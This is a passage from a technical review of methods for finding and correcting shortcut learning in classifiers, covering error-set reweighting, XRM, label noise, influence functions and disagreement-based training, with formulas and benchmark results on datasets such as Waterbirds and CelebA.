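| Waterbirds on water | Yes | 22% | 53% |

More than half of the images in the error set are shortcut-consistent, and the set leaves out almost two thirds of the landbirds on water. Liu and colleagues think the set contains many waterbirds on water because waterbirds are rare in the training set, so the first network tends to answer "landbird".

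When Liu and colleagues removed the images of waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. These images probably help by keeping the share of waterbirds similar on both backgrounds. In the original training set, 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with 2% of the birds on land. After the method repeats the error set 100 times, the shares are about 67% and 56%, so the background is a weak predictor of the bird. Without the extra waterbirds on water, the first share would drop to about 13%, and the background would again predict the bird, with waterbirds now more common on land.

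If the benefit comes from the new mixture, the particular images should matter little. Liu and colleagues confirmed this by replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group, which lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. Repeating only the images that conflict with the shortcut, identified from the true group labels, gave 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, much worse than the error set's 86.7% and 81.1%. So repeating the errors helps both by adding examples that contradict the shortcut and by compensating for rare labels.

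*Complexity Matters* (2024) gives another reason not to read the error set as such a list. It finds that the groups such methods infer overlap little with the true minority groups. It also points out that Just Train Twice assumes that, at some point in training, the model follows the shortcut more than the core feature.

Liu and colleagues found that frequently updating the error set as the second network improved lowered worst-group accuracy. It was 77.1% with updates every 10 epochs, 72.1% with every 20, 86.8% with every 30 and 88.6% with every 50. They don't have a full explanation. CVaR DRO, which chooses its examples again at every step, has a similar problem. On Waterbirds, its selection kept switching between groups, and at times it included only about 20% of the waterbirds on land. Once a network has learned the examples with extra weight, they stop being errors and lose that weight,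 even though it may still be necessary.

### Errors on held-out examples

The early stop in Just Train Twice is necessary because a network can memorise its training data. Automatic Feature Reweighting, the method of Qiu and colleagues, avoids the problem by looking for errors on examples that the network hasn't trained on. It trains a network normally, to convergence, on 80% of the training set. It then runs the network on the other 20% and gives each example the weight

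weight ∝ β × e^(−γp)

where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label, β is larger for rarer labels, and γ sets how strongly mistakes count. With γ = 4.4, a confident mistake has about 81 times the weight of a confident correct answer with the same label. On Waterbirds this changes the four groups' shares of the total weight, in the order of the table above, from 73%, 4%, 1% and 22% to 23%, 15%, 31% and 31%.

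Finally, the method retrains only the network's last layer on the weighted examples, with a penalty for large changes to that layer. This assumes that the earlier layers already represent the core feature, and there is evidence both for and against that assumption. Retraining one layer is quick, and the whole procedure took on average 6% longer than standard training, whereas Just Train Twice took about three times as long.

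Automatic Feature Reweighting reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA, 73.4% on MultiNLI and 68.7% on CivilComments, and beat Just Train Twice on the first three. Qiu and colleagues also tested it on a pneumonia task with chest X-rays from two sources, where the source is the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy on that task was 4.4% with standard training, 52.3% with Just Train Twice and 56.0% with Automatic Feature Reweighting.

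The method's weakest result relative to group DRO is on CelebA, which Qiu and colleagues traced to a limit on what can be learned from errors. The network does worst on blond men and second worst on blond women, but there are 14 times as many blond women. Both groups have the same label, so giving more weight to misclassified blond people mostly favours women. Qiu and colleagues trained a small neural network to find the weights that would best balance the groups, using only the first network's predictions and the correct labels, but it could not balance them. With weights based on the true groups, retraining the last layer reached 86%.

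### Choosing the settings requires knowing the shortcut

None of these methods needs group labels for the training data, but each has settings that someone must choose. Liu and colleagues chose theirs by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy, the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Learning from Failure fell to 44.1% on Waterbirds and 24.4% on CelebA. These four lower figures are all below those for standard training in the table above, although standard training used settings chosen by worst-group accuracy.

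The reason is that what the training errors indicate depends on the settings. Choosing settings by average accuracy generally led to longer training and weaker penalties on large weights, which give a network more opportunity to memorise the conflicting examples. As with spectral decoupling, someone has to know the shortcut to notice that the settings are bad.

Labelling a small number of images can be enough. Just Train Twice reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with a validation set of 119 images, but 76.0% with half as many. Automatic Feature Reweighting achieved nearly its full improvement on Waterbirds with about five labelled images. But the labels have to be correct. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports a case in which wrong group labels in the validation set led to the choice of a model that generalised poorly, although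 a better one was available.

Anyone who has such labels can also train on them directly. *Deep feature reweighting*, a method by Kirichenko and colleagues, retrains the last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. In Qiu and colleagues' comparison, it reached 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, better than any of the error-based methods above. But with only about five labelled images from Waterbirds, it did worse than standard training because it overfitted them.

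### Removing the labelled validation set

Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) argue in *Discovering Environments with XRM* that a method for discovering groups automatically defeats its purpose if it needs group labels to choose its settings. Their method, *cross-risk minimisation* (XRM), is meant to work without group labels.

XRM splits the training set randomly in half and trains one of two "twin" networks on each half, so every training example is new to one of the twins, which can't have memorised it. But an ordinary network gets many conflicting examples right even when they are new to it. On Waterbirds, a network trained in the standard way classifies more than 60% of the worst group correctly, so fewer than 40% of that group would appear among its mistakes.

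XRM makes the twins worse on purpose, by changing labels during training. If the twin that has not trained on an example predicts a different label for it, XRM may replace the example's label with that prediction. With n classes and a predicted probability p, the chance of a replacement is

(p − 1/n) × n/(n − 1)

With two classes, the probability of replacing the label is 2p − 1, where p is the confidence of the prediction. A prediction made with 95% confidence replaces the label 90% of the time, and one made with 50% confidence never does. The other twin then trains on the new label. If both twins have begun to rely on the background, waterbirds on land are gradually relabeled as landbirds, which makes the twins rely on the background even more.

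Pezeshki and colleagues also use the number of changed labels to choose the settings. They pick the twins with the most changed labels at the end of training, assuming that these rely most on the shortcut. They then mark every training and validation example that at least one twin gets wrong, judged by the example's original label. Each combination of mark and label defines a group, and any method that needs groups can use them.

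With these groups, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds, 89.1% on CelebA, 72.1% on MultiNLI and 72.2% on CivilComments. The average was 80.4%, compared with 80.5% for group DRO with human group labels. In the same comparison, with no group labels even for validation, Just Train Twice averaged 58.9%, below standard training's 63.9%. Like XRM, a method called BAM did well without labels, averaging 79.8%.

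XRM doesn't need the labels, but it still has to assume that the easier feature is the shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues tested what happens when this is false, using two-class versions of Colored MNIST in which shape and colour each predicted the label imperfectly. They treated either shape or colour as the core feature, with the other misleading in the test images. The training data are statistically indistinguishable within each pair of rows below.

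| How often each feature fits the training label | Core feature | Standard training | XRM with group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Shape | 37% | 71% |
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Colour | 85% | 57% |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Shape | 67% | 82% |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Colour | 75% | 40% |

XRM helps when shape is the core feature but does serious damage when colour is. The training data doesn't show which case applies, so someone has to decide whether to use XRM. This takes less knowledge than labelling groups, because the person only needs to know that the easiest feature to learn is probably the wrong one, without knowing what the shortcut is.

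### Wrong labels also produce errors

A confident mistake on a held-out example may also mean that the example's label is wrong. Pezeshki and colleagues mention CrossSplit, a method that treats such mistakes as signs of wrong labels. An example that conflicts with a shortcut should get more weight, but a mislabelled one should get less.

Even modest label noise can cause more training errors than the shortcut does. If 10% of the labels in the Waterbirds training set were wrong, about 455 shortcut-consistent images would be mislabeled, nearly twice the total number of conflicting images. A model that follows the background would predict their true labels, and each prediction would count as an error.

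Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, measured the effect on two methods that retrain only the last layer. The first, SELF, retrains it only on the misclassified examples with the highest loss. The second, RAD, comes from *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024). It finds errors with a linear model whose weights are penalized so heavily that the model should learn little except the shortcut. RAD then trains on all the examples, with extra weight on the errors. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

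| Share of wrong labels | SELF | RAD | RAD with corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.8% | 91.2% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 7.6% | 79.3% | 90.7% |
| 20% | 1.4% | 50.7% | 89.9% |
| 30% | 0.7% | 19.5% | 86.9% |

SELF collapses because the examples with the highest loss are mostly mislabelled, so it learns to give wrong answers. RAD fails more gradually because it also trains on the other examples. A loss designed to tolerate wrong labels would not solve the problem, because the model's predictions would still differ from the wrong labels and those examples would still enter the error set.

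The last column shows a remedy from Stromberg and colleagues. Before looking for errors, they replace each label with the majority label among the most similar images, as measured by the network's internal representation. This works well when images of the same class lie close together and the wrong labels are scattered at random. But the network that supplied the representation had trained on correct labels. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with noise throughout training in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, and accuracy at 30% noise was only 68.9%. When they put wrong labels only in the two conflicting groups, accuracy fell to 7.5% as the share of wrong labels in those groups rose from 10% to 60%.

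Other methods that emphasise high losses are also vulnerable to label noise. Jo and colleagues found that 30% noise cut Automatic Feature Reweighting from 88.3% to 52.9% on Waterbirds. Group DRO fell from 90.6% to 52.2%, despite having group labels for the training data. In *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023), Learning from Failure was the only method tested whose training collapsed when some labels were wrong.

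### Signals other than errors

Several researchers have responded by looking for the conflicting examples in other ways. In *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022) select examples on which the model is uncertain, whether or not its answer matches the label. In Stromberg and colleagues' comparison, this method scored almost the same on Waterbirds with 30% label noise (81.8%) as with clean labels (82.8%), but with clean labels it was 8 to 10 points behind the methods based on errors.

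Jo and colleagues use validation images from the groups that conflict with the shortcut as a reference set, and don't use the model's mistakes at all. Within each class, they calculate how to transform the distribution of training images into the distribution of reference images with the least total change, which depends on how different the images are in a pretrained network's representation. This calculation, known as *optimal transport*, also gives each training image a number f, which measures how much the total change would rise if that image counted for more. The image's weight in training is proportional to e^(−f/τ), where τ controls how uneven the weights are.

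A picture of a landbird in a forest, mislabelled "waterbird", gets a low weight because it doesn't look like the waterbirds on land in the reference set. So does a typical waterbird on open water. The method scored 90.9% on Waterbirds with clean labels and 85.3% with 30% label noise. But it relies on someone who knows the shortcut more heavily than Just Train Twice does, because it uses the labelled validation images to set the weights as well as to choose the settings.

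*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) instead flags training images on which a fully trained model is sensitive to small changes in the input. Giving these images more weight raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%. The procedure flagged about twice as many images as the minority groups contained, but this did little harm to the result. Just Train Twice also succeeds with an imprecise error set. The evidence so far comes from one run on one dataset.

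A training set may also contain several shortcuts. *Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of cows that mostly appear on grass in daylight and camels that mostly appear in the desert at night. A single error set divides the images only into right and wrong, and correcting for the background may leave the model relying on the lighting. Sebra removes each image from training once the model has learned it. The model first learns the images it can classify by background, then those it can classify by lighting, and only then has to learn the animals. The order in which images drop out ranks them from most to least dependent on shortcuts, and a second stage of training uses this ranking.

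Errors are still widely used. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025), for example, takes the mistakes of a deliberately biased model as group labels for group DRO. Many new methods also rely on group labels for validation. *ProME* (2026) needs no group labels for its training data, but it uses validation data with group labels to fit its final layer and to choose between models. One exception is *Let Samples Speak* (2025), which looks for clusters of similar examples and reports results comparable to those of methods that use group labels.

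Reweighting also can't help when the training set has no conflicting examples to give more weight to.

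## The view that influence functions can trace a shortcut to its training examples

A model learns a shortcut mainly from examples that it gets right, which an error set leaves out. *Influence functions* can help find these examples by estimating how a prediction would change if one training example had more or less weight. If the examples that most support a prediction all share an irrelevant feature, such as a watery background, the model may be using that feature, even when the prediction is correct.

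### The three terms of an influence score

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought influence functions from statistics to modern machine learning. They wanted to know how a prediction would change if the model had been trained without one example. Retraining for every example takes too long, so they estimated the effect of slightly changing the example's weight instead.

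At the end of training, if the loss has reached a minimum, the examples' gradients average to zero. Extra weight ε on one example upsets this balance, and the parameters have to shift to restore it. To a first approximation,

shift in parameters = −ε × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the training loss)

H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how quickly the average gradient changes as the parameters move. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the change in that loss. Koh and Liang's score is positive when extra weight makes the test loss worse. Many later researchers reverse the sign, so that a positive score means the training example helps:

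score = (gradient of the test loss)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the training loss)

- The gradient of the test loss shows which changes to the parameters would affect this prediction.
- The gradient of the training loss shows which changes the training example pushes for, and how hard.
- The inverse Hessian sets how far the parameters give way. A push moves them further in directions where the other training examples offer little resistance.

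Removing one of n training examples amounts to lowering its weight by 1/n. Koh and Liang tested influence-function estimates on a logistic regression trained on handwritten digits. They removed each of the 500 most influential images in turn and retrained the model each time. The actual changes in test loss closely matched the estimates.

### Finding what the supporting examples share

In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) used these scores to look for shortcuts in BERT, a language model. They trained it on 10,000 sentence pairs from MultiNLI to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. One suspected shortcut is to answer yes whenever the two sentences share most of their words. They tested the model on 30 pairs from HANS, a diagnostic dataset in which the sentences always overlap in this way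 but yes is the right answer for only half of the pairs.

In one case the model correctly judged that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary." The training pairs that most supported this answer had nothing to do with the passive voice. One consisted of the same sentence twice, and another paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". The two texts in each pair had words in common, so the model may have reached the right answer through the shortcut. An error-based method would have missed this case because the answer was correct.

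The influence scores reflected what the model depended on. When Han and colleagues removed the 10% of training examples with the most positive scores and retrained, confidence in the original predictions fell by an average of 11.6%. Removing a random 10% changed it by 0.1%.

To measure the role of overlap, the researchers fitted a quadratic curve relating each training pair's overlap to its influence score. A large positive coefficient means that pairs with high overlap are concentrated among the most influential, whether they support or oppose the prediction. The average coefficient was about 0.0033 on HANS, regardless of the model's answer, and 0.00065 on 50 ordinary MultiNLI pairs. The model evidently relied less on overlap for ordinary text. Han and colleagues caution that finding a feature in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model used it.

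Someone also has to notice what the examples have in common, which is difficult with long texts. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) therefore highlights the words that contribute most to each example's influence. It tests this on film reviews, some of which contain a numerical rating. The model was supposed to judge the reviewer's opinion from the text, but reversing the rating changed its answer for 34% of the test reviews.

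When influence scores treated every word in a review as equally important, a rating never appeared among the five highest-ranked words. Adding word-level gradients put a rating in the top five 98% of the time, compared with 64% for word-level gradients on the test review alone.

The combination also helped people. Nine graduate students tried to identify shortcuts that the researchers had planted in the reviews. They succeeded in 3.7% of cases with influential examples alone, 31.6% with highlighted words in the test review, and 47.0% with highlighted words in the influential examples. Most of those who saw only the influential examples gave up early.

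Pezeshkpour and colleagues also found a pattern they had not planted or known about. For a model that answered yes-or-no questions, the training examples behind its mistakes tended to share the wording of the test question, such as "Is X the same as Y?" Changing this to "Is X different from Y?" should have reversed every answer, but it reversed only 23% of them. The researchers say the method's biggest limitation is that it needs a good validation set. In the rating experiment, every test review contained a rating.

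### Changing the model with the scores

Influence scores can also become part of training. Han and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Influence Tuning*, start from the idea that two training examples with the same label should support a prediction about equally, whatever their shortcut. They pick an example and compare two groups with the same label. Group A has the same shortcut value as the chosen example and group B has a different one. Training then alternates between the ordinary loss and

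influence loss = (average score of group A − average score of group B)²

In one test, BERT had to tell short sentences from long ones. A prefix word matched the label in 90% of the training sentences but only half of the test sentences. BERT scored 76.0% on the test set after ordinary training and 80.5% after influence tuning, while a model trained without the prefixes scored 85.0%. In a harder grammatical task, the core feature was whether the main verb ended in "-ing" and the shortcut was whether the sentence began with "the" or "a". Influence tuning raised accuracy on this task from 75.3% to 88.2%.

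These gains depend on labels for the shortcut. With labels for only 5% of the training examples, influence tuning still beat ordinary training on both tasks, averaging 78.2% and 81.7%. Those averages exclude runs that failed to fit the training data.

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, delete harmful examples instead. They first estimate how much each training example raises or lowers the margin on each validation example, using a relative of influence functions called TRAK. They average these effects within each validation group and combine the groups into one score:

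A_i = Σ_g e^(ℓ_g) τ_g,i / Σ_g e^(ℓ_g)

Here τ_g,i is the average effect of training example i on group g, and ℓ_g is the model's loss on that group, so groups with high losses count more. The method then removes every training example with a negative score and trains a new model on the rest.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. CelebA-Age is a task of telling young faces from old ones, with gender as the shortcut.

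| Method | Group labels used | CelebA-Age | CelebA hair colour | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| Automatic D3M | None | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 61.0 | 81.6 | 63.6 | 72.6 |
| D3M | Validation | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

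The automatic version infers groups by comparing which training examples the predictions depend on. It still relies on some human knowledge, because for MultiNLI the researchers chose, by inspection, the pattern that separated sentences with negation from those without.

On Waterbirds, D3M did slightly worse than deep feature reweighting, which scored 89.0% by training directly on the labelled validation images. D3M's lead over Just Train Twice is uncertain, because Just Train Twice scored 63.6% in this comparison but Liu and colleagues reported 86.7%, almost the same as D3M. On CelebA-Age, where the results are more distinctive, the training set has 40,000 images that fit the shortcut and 10,000 that conflict with it, so balancing the groups means deleting 30,000. Jain and colleagues got a better result by deleting about 10,000.

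### Why the examples that teach a shortcut score so low

The gradient of the training loss contains the same weight, 1/(1 + e^m), which shrinks as an example's margin m grows. Koh and Liang point out that this factor gives high-loss examples more influence, so outliers can dominate. It also gives a typical example that is consistent with the shortcut a tiny influence score.

The earlier model with 95 consistent cases and 5 conflicting ones makes this concrete. Suppose that it uses only the shortcut, with its best weight of 2.94. The Hessian is then a single number, 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. For a new case where the shortcut is right, the scores of one consistent and one conflicting training case are:

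- consistent: 0.05 × 0.05 / 0.0475 = 0.053
- conflicting: −0.05 × 0.95 / 0.0475 = −1

The conflicting example has 19 times the influence of the consistent one, although the model learned the shortcut from consistent examples. The gap widens as the model becomes more confident. If a network gives the consistent example a margin of 5 and the remaining factors are equal, the ratio is about 140.

The low score is accurate. Removing one consistent case and retraining lowers the shortcut's weight by 0.0106, and the influence function predicts 0.0105. One such case matters little when 94 others have the same effect. But the estimates are inaccurate for the group of cases that teaches the shortcut. Removing 90 consistent cases would leave five cases of each kind and bring the weight down to zero, whereas adding up the 90 separate estimates predicts a weight of 2.0.

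The influence of outliers may also explain some of what D3M removes. On CelebA-Age, the groups of images with the most negative scores included young people with "gray hair". Many of the images were mislabelled, for example because the hair was really platinum blond. Removing such images can help, but they are not typical examples of the link between age and gender.

### Attempts to repair the scores

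One repair is to measure the effect on the test example's margin instead of its loss. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) uses the margin log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of the correct label. This removes the test example's factor of 1 − p, so a confident correct prediction no longer makes all the scores small. But the training example keeps its own factor of 1 − p. In the small model, the two scores become 1.05 and −20, so the second is still 19 times as large in magnitude as the first.

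TRAK also averages over models trained on random subsets of the data, partly to deal with duplicated examples and redundant features. A network that never trained on an unusual example will probably be less confident about it than one that memorised it, so averaging restores some of the example's weight. Averaging restores less weight to an example that fits the shortcut, because the shortcut gives the right answer whether or not the network trained on that example.

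Normalising the scores deals with the training factor directly. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, look for the example that would change a prediction most for a fixed amount of change to the model as a whole. One version of their score is

relative score = score / (length of H⁻¹ × gradient of the training loss)

In logistic regression, the example's weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The consistent and conflicting cases above then score 0.05 and −0.05.

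Barshan and colleagues tested their approach, relative influence, on an image classifier by collecting the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. Ordinary influence functions returned only 4,869 different images, and the model gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.51. Relative influence returned 26,430 different images, with an average probability of 0.93. It therefore finds many typical, confidently classified examples that ordinary influence functions miss.

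But a relative score no longer estimates what would happen without the example. In a separate test on handwritten digits, removing the top examples by relative influence changed the model about a tenth as much as removing the top examples by ordinary influence. Han and Tsvetkov show that in a network's last layer, a similar normalised score reduces to the similarity between the network's internal representations of two texts. That similarity does not measure how much the network learned from either text.

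Using *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved earlier in training, can also recover some of the lost signal. TracIn, a method by Pruthi and colleagues, leaves out the Hessian, multiplies the two gradients at each checkpoint and adds up the results. At the start of training in the small model, every case has a weight of 0.5, so the products are 0.25 for a consistent case and −0.25 for a conflicting one. By the end, they are 0.0025 and −0.0475. Including the early checkpoints therefore counts the effect that consistent cases had on the model before it became confident.

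Han and Tsvetkov's sentence-length experiment supports looking early in training. The difference in influence between sentences with the same prefix and those with different prefixes was greatest near the start. The influence scores were normalised, so the shrinking weight does not explain the later decline.

Each training example has little effect on its own, so it helps to score groups. D3M averages effects over groups of validation examples and removes training examples according to the sign of the result, so it can remove an example even if its harmful effect is small. Jain and colleagues also averaged scores over groups of training images that shared an age label and another attribute. Deleting the five most harmful groups raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA-Age from 56.7% to 68.4%. Choosing individual images raised it further, to 75.6%, but deleting groups made it clearer what kind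 of data was responsible. Adding up individual scores still doesn't account for how examples substitute for one another, as in the case of the 90 removals.

### Accuracy in deep networks

All of these scores also depend on how well the estimate works outside simple models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) points out that influence functions need only a strict local minimum, not a convex loss as is commonly believed. The score then predicts how that minimum would move. But neural networks often don't meet this condition, because training usually stops before it converges and the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions. The standard fix is *damping*, which adds a small amount to the Hessian so that it has a usable inverse. Damping also changes what the score estimates, which is no longer exactly the effect of retraining without the example.

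Park and colleagues compared methods by training networks on 100 random halves of a dataset and checking whether each method's scores predicted which halves would give higher margins. Influence functions did much worse than TRAK on both images and text. TRAK was as accurate as *datamodels*, which learn the effects of examples by training thousands of networks, but used less than a hundredth of the computation.

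Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million parameters, and their largest model had 52 billion. They made this feasible by approximating the Hessian with EK-FAC. They checked their estimates against the trained model's predicted response to a small change in the data, rather than full retraining. Patterns of influence varied considerably with model size, so they were unsure how far their findings applied to the larger assistant whose answers they were studying.

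Newer work has reduced the computation needed for influence scores and found more uses for them. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) stores training gradients for reuse, so each new query does not require another pass through the data. *ZOIF* (2026) uses influence scores to select training data for language models. Checking the scores still takes a lot of computation. The retraining needed to validate them in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

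In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of whether high-scoring examples contain what a language model learned from them. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words), with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They took test sentences that only the model trained on all the sentences handled correctly, and examined the ten training sentences with the highest scores.

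The results depended heavily on the property. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the relevant pattern. Only 30% did for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", although a simple keyword search found these every time. The best figure for facts was 35%, but many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant, for example because they mentioned Paris but not France. With facts, normalising also gave too much weight to very short texts, such as a place name and a date.

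These percentages come from a comparison that is rarely available. Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted each training sentence's influence on an incorrect sentence from its influence on a correct one that differed only in the property being studied. Influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the right examples for reflexives or for words such as "anymore" that need a negation. The equivalent for Waterbirds would be to compare the same gull on water and in a forest, but someone would already have to suspect the background to make that comparison.

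## The view that only disagreement between equally accurate models reveals a shortcut

Two pictures of the same gull, one on water and one in a forest, could show whether a classifier relies on the bird or the background, but a training set may contain nothing like the second picture. If relying on the background gives the correct label on every training example, a model that does so makes no errors for further training to correct. Some researchers therefore train several models that fit the labels equally well and look for new examples on which the models disagree.

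### When every training example fits the shortcut

In the earlier example without the 5 conflicting cases, each of the remaining 95 affects both features equally, so reweighting the cases cannot favour one feature over the other.

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) tested this situation on a version of Waterbirds whose training set has no conflicting images. Standard training classified only 7.0% of the worst group correctly. Just Train Twice reached 26.5% and group DRO reached 47.1%, both below the 50% expected from guessing. Group labels are of little use here because only two groups remain, and the background matches the bird in both. The two methods may have beaten standard training because some backgrounds are harder to recognise than others, which would let reweighting help a little.

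D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. The 95 cases are an example, because the model's margin on all of them depends only on the sum of its two weights. Fitting the labels favors a large sum but does not determine how much of it should come from each feature.

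Not every shortcut is a case of underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-lesion classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may have reflected information missing from the image, in which case the most accurate model for the training data would have had to use them. On Waterbirds, by contrast, a model could ignore the background without losing accuracy.

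To show that the problem is common, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same networks repeatedly, changing only details such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The models had similar held-out accuracy but differed on tests for particular weaknesses. This happened in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. If the training data had simply been wrong for the task, all the models should have failed in the same way.

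### Training models to disagree

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, deliberately uses this freedom. It trains one network with several output layers, or *heads*, each making its own predictions. Every head must fit the labelled training data, but the heads must also make statistically independent predictions on a second, unlabelled set of examples. If the labelled pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, and the unlabelled ones include cows in the desert, one head may classify by animal and another by background.

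With two heads, the loss is

loss = cross-entropy of both heads on the labelled data + λ₁ × I + λ₂ × R

I is the *mutual information* between the heads' predictions y₁ and y₂ on the unlabelled data:

I = Σ p(y₁, y₂) log [p(y₁, y₂) / (p(y₁) p(y₂))]

The sum covers every pair of labels. It is zero when one head's prediction carries no information about the other's. A head could also make the sum zero by giving every unlabelled example the same label, so the last term, R, penalises heads whose overall mix of labels differs from an expected mix.

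D-BAT, a method that Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) describe in *Agree to Disagree*, trains separate networks one after the other. The first trains in the standard way. The second has to fit the same labels while minimising its agreement with the first on unlabelled data. With two classes, the penalty on each unlabelled example is

A = −log[p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)]

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first network gives to label 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two networks would answer differently if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Pagliardini and colleagues derive the penalty from a worst-case argument. Nobody knows the correct labels of the new examples, so a second model that fits the training labels but otherwise contradicts the first shows how wrong the first could be. (XRM also compares two networks, but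 it pushes both towards the shortcut.)

The two terms behave differently in the small example. Suppose the first model follows the shortcut and always gives its answer a probability of 95%. The second model fits the 95 labelled cases just as well and follows either the shortcut or the core feature with the same confidence. The table shows the average value of each term when both labels are equally common in the unlabelled data.

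| Unlabelled cases | Second model follows | D-BAT's term (A) | DivDis's term (I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conflicting | Shortcut | 2.35 | 0.38 |
| All conflicting | Core feature | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Half conflicting | Shortcut | 2.35 | 0.38 |
| Half conflicting | Core feature | 1.23 | 0.00 |

When the features conflict in every unlabelled case, D-BAT's term strongly favours the core feature, but DivDis's term is the same for both rules. This is because DivDis's term measures how dependent the two models' answers are, and models that always give opposite answers are as dependent as models that always agree. Lee and colleagues wanted this property because a model can contradict another everywhere while using the same feature in reverse.

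D-BAT is vulnerable to that problem when half of the unlabelled cases are consistent. A model that reversed the shortcut everywhere would have a penalty of 0.10, compared with 1.23 for a model that used the core feature. But it would get every training label wrong, so whether training produces it depends on how heavily the penalty is weighted relative to the labels.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove a similar result for the case where colour and shape predict the label equally well and the first model uses only colour. If the unlabelled data contain only combinations of colour and shape that never occur in training, the second model will use only shape.

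### Choosing between the models

Nothing so far shows which model is right. In DivDis, Lee and colleagues select the unlabelled examples on which the heads differ most, have someone label a few of them, and keep the head that gets the most right. Labelling one picture of a cow in the desert could be enough to choose between the heads.

Labelling random examples also works but is less efficient, because the heads agree on many of them. Lee and colleagues prove that the best of N heads can be found with probability 1 − δ from

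number of random labels = 2 ln(2N/δ) / Δ²

where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the next best. With two heads and a gap of 50 percentage points, 36 labels give a 95% chance of choosing correctly.

A person can also choose between heads without new labels by checking which part of an image each head responds to. In one test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and in training the digit always indicated which vehicle was shown. A heat map for a single training image showed that one head responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle. To choose between them, a person only had to know that the task was about vehicles.

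### Results with a perfect shortcut

Lee and colleagues also removed the conflicting examples from CelebA and MultiNLI. In their CelebA task, the model had to judge whether a person's mouth was slightly open, and the shortcut was lipstick. DivDis used two heads and 16 labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 7.0% | 57.0% | 22.8% |
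| Just Train Twice | 26.5% | 51.2% | 40.5% |
| Group DRO | 47.1% | 59.3% | 39.8% |
| DivDis | 82.4% | 85.6% | 71.5% |

DivDis had an advantage here because only it received unlabelled examples in which the features predicted different labels. In a fairer comparison, where the other methods received labelled examples from the new distribution, DivDis with 4 such labels still did better than standard training or deep feature reweighting with 128. Choosing between two rules already learned apparently takes far fewer labels than teaching a network a new one. But labels are still needed to determine which rule is right, and disagreement mainly shows which examples are worth labelling.

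Disagreement helps less when the training set does contain conflicting examples. On the original Waterbirds, DivDis scored 85.6%, about the same as Just Train Twice, but on CelebA's hair-colour task it scored 55.0%, about 26 points lower than Just Train Twice. DivDis scored higher on both datasets when the researchers chose the settings by average accuracy, because its results depended much less on that choice.

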